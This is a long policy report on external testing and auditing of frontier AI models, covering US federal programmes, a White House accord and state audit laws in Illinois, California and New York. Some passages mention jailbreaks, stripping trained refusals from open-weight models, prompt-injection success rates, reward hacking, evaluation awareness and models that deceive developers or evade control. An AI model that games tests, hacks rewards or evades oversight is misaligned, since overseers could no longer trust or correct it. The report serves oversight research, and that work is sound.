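### How the AI Safety Index treats outside testing

The Index has no separate score for outside testing. It groups 37 indicators into six domains, and six of the indicators are in the Risk Assessment domain. Three of those six cover a company's internal tests. The other three cover whether outsiders review the company's own evaluations, whether they get meaningful access to a model before release, and whether the company pays people who report safety flaws.

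Seven experts grade the companies, though not every expert grades every domain. In each domain they grade, experts give a company one letter and decide how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them to get the domain grade. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades. If the experts weighted all six Risk Assessment indicators equally, outside testing would make up half of that domain's grade and one-twelfth of the overall grade.

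In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for Risk Assessment. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral failed. The three C+ grades don't reflect differences in outside testing. The institute praised OpenAI's varied use of outside testers, while a reviewer faulted Anthropic for "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Anthropic apparently made up for this with strong internal tests. The evidence ends on 3 June, before METR's staff began working inside Anthropic.

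Having many testers does not guarantee independence either. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) listed nine bodies that had tested for OpenAI, but one was the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The 2026 survey therefore asked developers about each tester's financial and governance ties. Reviewers noted that Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, offers to pay its outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

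The Index's main weakness is that it relies on what companies choose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI, which had answered before, was among those that did not.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy, which affects part of the Index. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and on another for answering the institute's own survey. Both indicators are in the information-sharing domain, so they can affect a company's overall grade but not its Risk Assessment grade.

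### Why open weights change the problem

DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. If a tester finds a month after release that an open-weight model can help an amateur build a weapon, the developer can take down the original files but cannot delete the copies that other people have.

The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Classifiers usually run alongside a model on the developer's servers, so someone with a private copy can leave them out. Alder's refusals of dangerous requests are trained into its weights, but a user can weaken them by training the model further on examples of compliance. The developer cannot monitor private copies, ban their users or make them install a fix. When UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI could change its safeguards for every customer. Alder's developer could offer a corrected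 version, but a malicious user would keep the old one.

This makes testing before release more important and harder to do well. If outsiders test only whether Alder refuses dangerous requests, they learn little about what it will do once someone has removed the refusals. They need to retrain it before testing it, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Open weights make auditing easier in one respect, because they give outsiders deeper technical access than most evaluators get from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone with enough computing power can examine the model's internals, suppress patterns linked to evaluation awareness and repeat another tester's work. They need no contract, and the developer cannot redact their report.

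However, publishing a model's weights does not give auditors the incident reports, training records or minutes of the decision to publish that they would need to judge the company. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers that release open weights were more transparent on average than those that don't, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half.

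### Tests after release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month it came out. CAISI compared the model with others on a range of benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. That puts it roughly level with the best models of August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

If that gap holds, an ability that appears in a closed model today may be available without safeguards in about eight months, so a good test of the closed model also helps governments prepare for the open one. But the gap is an average across many benchmarks, and it could be smaller for one dangerous skill. METR's fairly reassuring findings about GPT-5 don't apply to V4 Pro, because GPT-5 is a different model and OpenAI could monitor and restrict it.

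In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that security flaws and censorship could put app developers, consumers and US national security at risk. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so its findings need an independent check. Researchers in any country can run similar tests on the same models because the weights are open.

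Private testers also compare models after release. In late 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If both figures allow 15 attempts, and attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a single attack worked about 0.16% of the time on Argon and 17% on Nemotron.

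Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, but closed models also did badly on some tests. Grok 4.7 had a reward-hacking rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that a business that hosts an open-weight model itself needs to know the model is reasonably well aligned by default. With a closed model, the developer can add protection on its own servers.

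Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also has business ties to the industry. Its platform was among the nine testers recorded for OpenAI, and it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. It still published the result for Nvidia's Nemotron, which was the worst on the prompt-injection test.

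## The US federal government: voluntary testing and a company accord

The agency that evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release also tests American models before release, if their developers agree. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. President Biden created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute.

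### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

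In February 2025 the institute authorised its first private evaluator, Scale AI, which mainly sells training data to AI developers. A developer could have Scale test its model and then choose whether to share the results with the government, so it could withhold bad ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to help protect American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation. The second task is in tension with neutral testing, since a damaging report on an American model could give a foreign regulator a reason to act.

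In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

By then, CAISI was already losing its leaders and publishing less. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office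 that oversees CAISI, became acting director.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered officials in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 8 November it still had no permanent head and was publishing no research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

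Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others thought the move might bring CAISSI more influence and money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its results even though its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so close ties to a head of government do not have to prevent publication. The bigger problem is that CAISSI does not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered them.

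Sources disagree about CAISSI's budget. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, while Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives $15 million. Neither cites an official document. Transformer writes that AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff and almost six times its funding. If AISI's budget is about $80 million, that funding ratio fits the higher figure better. Either amount is small for an agency that is supposed to test every leading developer's models.

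AISI also appears to be finding more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is not conclusive, because the American testers may report some findings only in classified form.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to show the government their most capable models early. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) notes that the order broke with his administration's hands-off policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

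The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the procedure. For Alder, it would work like this:

1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
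2. Alder's developer asks the government whether Alder is covered, possibly while the model is still in development.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing Alder to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They might include power companies or hospitals that could use Alder to strengthen their defences before attackers have it.

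Thirty days would be much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, but it is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the order's terms. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

The order defines covered models only by their cyber abilities. If Alder could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, the procedure would not cover it. It also would not cover a model that deceives its developers, unless that model was also good at hacking.

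The order does not specify who tests the models. The NSA's director decides which ones qualify, but the 30 days of access go to "the Federal Government". NIST has only a consulting role in designing the procedure, and the order does not mention CAISI, although CNA reports that the center plays a part in the resulting framework.

The order does not let the government stop a release. If officials discovered on the 29th day that Alder could shut down a power grid, they could tell the developer and ask it to wait. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review that is too short. The order also provided no new money for the work.

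### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework almost on schedule. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials told a handful of companies that the administration would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies that had not attended the briefing might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining.

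In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The administration does not appear to have published the framework since.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from them. But the government could publish the rules on eligibility, timing and confidentiality without revealing the tests. Unless it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer followed the procedure.

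The Federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The proposal seems a good way to avoid private evaluators' conflict of interest, though it would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

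### When the government blocked a model anyway

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Financial Express instead links the restrictions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

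CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. The administration later lifted the restrictions. Sexton writes that it did not explain why or say what had changed to make the model safe.

The government can therefore block a model in practice without a published threshold, an audit or a stated reason, even though the executive order gives it no such power. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such restriction, and asks whether officials would have reacted the same way to a jailbreak of that model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants mandatory disclosures and access to the courts whenever the government tries to restrict a model. Both would be useful whether or not Congress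 makes testing compulsory, because a developer that knows the reason for a ban can fix the fault or challenge the evidence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In May Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI test its models, so the two voluntary schemes cover different companies.

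The Accord calls for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
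- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The auditor's task concerns the company's controls more than the model, unlike most of the outside testing in earlier sections. If Alder's developer claimed that its monitors would catch a hacking attempt, the auditor would examine the monitors. This is closer to a true audit than a pre-release test is, and it could cover models the company uses only internally, but it would not establish whether Alder is safe to release.

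The Accord's wording is weak, saying only that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the federal committee that screens foreign investment argues that nobody can break a promise phrased as a belief about what companies should do. The companies use "will" only for their promises to meet regularly and set standards. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reads the text more generously, as committing the companies to the four layers whether or not these become law. Under either reading, the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that does nothing.

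The committee the former official worked for must by law make its agreements with companies effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord might be effective, but it provides no way to verify, monitor or enforce compliance. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Trump had also spoken of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without saying who would sit on it or how it would work.

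Crowell &amp; Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the promise to set standards together can raise antitrust concerns because it involves cooperation between competitors, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A standard written by a public body would largely avoid this problem. The Accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time".

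### The December deadlines

On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other senior officials. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to finish its own work.

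It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the Accord's first dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. The statement lists SpaceX where the Accord listed xAI.

| Layer | Date agreed on 3 December | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Companies announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover, and when they must be working |
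| Internal team | In place by 31 December 2026 | Its size, and its authority over product teams |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, standard, access, completion date and publication |
| Board committee | Companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 | What follows if it finds that the company has not complied |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies also promised plans for handling cyber and biological risks, and that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting added "heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The meeting also made the promises easier to check, because Meta now has until 31 December to have an auditor, whereas the September text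 set no deadline.

Oddly, the companies have 28 days to hire an auditor but another month to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. The board committees are due to review compliance by the end of January. An auditor hired on 31 December would have at most a month before then, and even the lowest grade of audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues takes weeks to a few months. The committees will probably hold their first review without a finished audit.

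The short deadline also gives companies a reason to meet the commitment with an evaluator they already have. Anthropic's agreement with METR took about a month of difficult negotiation after Amodei's public pledge, even though METR already knew the company well. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", and OpenAI has already said its November pilots support its commitments. Relying on an existing evaluator would be reasonable if it could examine the controls as a whole, but a team with access to one training run could not do so.

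Nobody has defined what qualifies a firm as an auditor. The word "independent" appears in the Accord, but no public body decides whether a firm fits that description. An accounting firm with no AI experience could qualify, and so could a testing company that earns most of its income from the developer it audits.

The missing standard is partly a scientific problem. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight, but may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. An auditor can therefore follow accepted methods for checking whether the company keeps proper logs, but has to judge for itself whether the agents in those logs behaved safely.

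Under the Accord, auditors' reports go to the board committee and do not have to be published. Suppose Alder's developer pays a firm to read its policies for three days, while a competitor lets evaluators search its monitoring logs for three months. Both companies could announce that an independent auditor had found that their controls worked. Customers could not tell the two audits apart unless the companies published the scope, the access and the main findings.

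### The case for self-policing

Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. He argues that restrictions would stifle a technology in which the United States is competing with China. In the June executive order, he also presented working closely with industry as the way to rapidly deploy the best and most secure technology against threats to the country.

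Speed is the best reason for this approach. Developers release frontier models every few months, and even Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting, concedes that a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. Tests that Congress writes into law today may be obsolete before the law takes effect. Companies can change their controls within days of an incident, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it began to investigate them.

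The Fable 5 directive provides another argument against a law made specifically for blocking models. If officials can use a general power over exports to punish a company they dislike, they might be more tempted to use such a law the same way.

But self-policing works only if companies put safety ahead of their commercial interests when the two conflict, and the Accord does not change those interests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their test break-ins themselves, but Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper report. Amodei, one of the Accord's signatories, now wants more than the Accord. In December he set out five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

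### The case for compulsory vetting

Sexton wants the government to regulate the most capable AI models before they reach the public, as it does with cars, medicines and nuclear power, and to block the release of any model that fails. A developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, and is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result. He also argues that compulsory vetting would make the government more predictable, because a fixed procedure would replace decisions that depend on who has influence with the president.

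The comparison with cars is imperfect. A crash test measures roughly the same thing every year, but AI testers have to keep inventing harder tests and account for models that recognise when they are being tested. These are good reasons to require outside examination before setting a legal pass mark.

Sexton considers two ways to organise the vetting. CAISSI could do it, with clear authority and easier access to classified information, but it might be slow and would be exposed to political pressure. Or the government could license private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. They could be faster and more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them. In either case, he wants CAISSI to have at least $100 million a year, roughly seven to ten times its present budget.

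The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, takes the second route. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. Crowell & Moring writes that the bill, like the Accord, includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk in Alder would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

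That would give an outside finding a legal consequence, which no current federal arrangement does. But Sexton points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should go on sale. If Alder's auditors had serious doubts about a model but no evidence of imminent catastrophe, the developer could still release it. A political appointee would also decide whether to intervene, as happened with Fable 5.

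Congress was still considering the bill in late October. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service mentions another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. Its title suggests that it is mainly about discrimination.

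*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies first define hazard levels for AI, as the government already does for nuclear sites, and publish them within six months. Each level would have required safeguards. Independent examiners inside the companies would check these safeguards, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

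This sequence is more sensible than the Accord's, because the examiners would know what they were checking before they started. Six months is ambitious, though, because the agencies would have to agree on how to measure loss of control, and evaluators do not yet have a settled test for it. The agencies could publish the cyber levels first, since the NSA has already had to choose a threshold for hacking ability under the June order.

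## US state laws: Illinois, California and New York

Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers starting in 2028 under Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Later that month, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the law as the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. Congress is considering whether to require such audits.

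The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. A legal requirement also applies to competitors that would not have complied voluntarily.

### Which developers Illinois covers

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law applies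 wherever a developer is based, as long as people in Illinois can use its models.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. This is broader than President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which selects models only by their hacking ability.

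### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of third parties to assess risk, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has met these requirements.

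Suppose Alder's developer has a framework that requires two biosecurity tests and a named executive's approval for every release. If the approval were missing, the auditor would have to report this as a material deviation and explain it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them.

The Act does not require the auditor to test Alder or to decide whether two biosecurity tests were enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. That is a real change, but companies still choose most of those processes.

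The framework has to address internal use of models, so the audit covers that use, which a pre-release test misses. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

### The auditor's independence and access

The developer picks its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. This would rule out an investor such as Microsoft as an auditor of OpenAI. It is less clear whether consulting fees, like those Enron paid Arthur Andersen, count as a financial interest. The auditor's fee also cannot depend on the audit's result.

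An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but no public body checks this in advance. The Act also requires the audit to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking, but it cannot withhold a trade secret needed for the audit. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI withhold information to protect its intellectual property.

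Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. However, the exception for trade secrets could cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's study of the company's research speed.

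The attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy in the same ways. Another clause implies that the state may sometimes hold an unredacted version, but gives it no clear right to one. A state lawyer deciding whether to sue might therefore never see the most important passage.

### An annual audit does not clear a release

The audit is due every year, regardless of what the developer releases. A large developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this report and the annual audit as separate requirements. The law does not require an auditor's approval before a release, or let the state refuse a release because a model is unsafe.

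The Act contains one requirement that resembles a licence, but it involves no safety information. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts. Failing to file it can cost $1,000 a day.

If an audit finds problems, the attorney general can sue the developer. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Nobody else can sue under the Act.

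These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold. It is also roughly the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an AAL-2 audit, so a first fine for skipping the audit might cost no more than a good audit. The duty to publish the findings may be a stronger deterrent.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois also gives whistleblowers more protection than California or New York. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors among the recipients. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why employees who talk to evaluators might want that protection too. Other whistleblower laws may protect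 them.

### California's lost audit clauses

California's legislature voted for annual audits two years before Illinois did. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the models it covered to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's bill text, the attorney general could have seen the unredacted audit report on request. The bill would also have required safety testing before release, according to The Hill. It was stricter on both points than the law Illinois later passed.

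A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, also required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law Newsom signed that September did not include this requirement.

SB 53 instead requires disclosure. When releasing a model, a large developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risks (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) paraphrases this as their involvement "(if any)", so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The companies at the 2024 Seoul summit had made a similar promise, but SB 53 adds a civil penalty for noncompliance, which the attorney general can enforce (California Governor's Office, 2025).

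### California's two laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills about auditors. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI demands "sustained action from every level of government".

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria for expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations as a condition of building or selling AI. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the scheme voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark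 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

SB 813 gives developers one incentive to use the audit standards identified under it. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to one of those standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Alder's developer follows its published framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires it to do so. A test of Alder's hacking ability probably would not count, so METR and Apollo could go on running such tests without registering.

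To register, auditors describe their services, methods and any certifications, but AB 1405 does not require the agency to test their competence first. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Some of those rules are more specific than the ones in Illinois:

- Auditors may not assess their own work.
- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the client while they are auditing it.
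- Anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.
- The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor had.

The rule about jobs concerns the kind of conflict that METR disclosed in its study of Anthropic. Licensed accountants are exempt from the specific independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

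### Disclosure, registration and audit

These laws create three kinds of obligation. A duty to disclose requires Alder's developer to tell the public how far outsiders took part in assessing the model, and the developer may lawfully answer "not at all". A register limits which firms may sell the developer an audit and lets the state remove bad ones, but the developer does not have to hire any of them. Only a duty to be audited forces the developer to hire an auditor and open its records.

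Illinois requires independent audits but has no public body to approve auditors. California is setting up a process for approving them, but does not require developers to use it. A company could sensibly meet its Illinois duty by hiring an auditor designated by California, though neither state requires this.

### New York's RAISE Act

The final version of New York's RAISE Act also dropped its audit requirement. As first introduced, the bill would have made large developers retain third-party auditors and submit annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a complete rewrite, and signed the bill in December 2025 with a plan to amend it largely to follow California's law. She signed the amendments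 on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that describes in detail how they use third parties to assess the potential for catastrophe, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A company that promises outside tests in its plan must therefore have them done, but it can promise very little. Unlike California's law, New York's also creates an office, funded by fees on developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce the law and issue rules.

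### A release in March 2028

Suppose Alder's developer passed the revenue threshold years ago, trained Alder with more than 10²⁶ operations, and releases it on 15 March 2028.

| Law | What the developer must have done by then | What an outsider must have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Filed its disclosure statement; published a framework and a release report | Nothing; the duty to hire an annual auditor has begun, but no audit has to be complete |
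| California SB 53 | Published a framework and a release report that covers the role of outside evaluators | Nothing |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | Nothing; the state's criteria for auditors should exist |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing | Nothing; the register may not open until January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published a safety plan that covers its use of third parties | Nothing |

The exception in all three states is an outside check that the developer has promised in its own framework or plan.

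Illinois sets no date for the first audit report. The developer could hire its auditor in November 2028 and receive the report in spring 2029. If the report found that Alder had gone on sale without the executive's approval, the model would have been on the market for about a year before the public knew.

A newer company would have even more time. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 31 March, which is after the release.

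Some delay is reasonable because the Illinois framework and audit duties start on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record to examine. But the legislature could have set a deadline for the first report that allowed for this.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also act after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and misled the public about safety. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had decided to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

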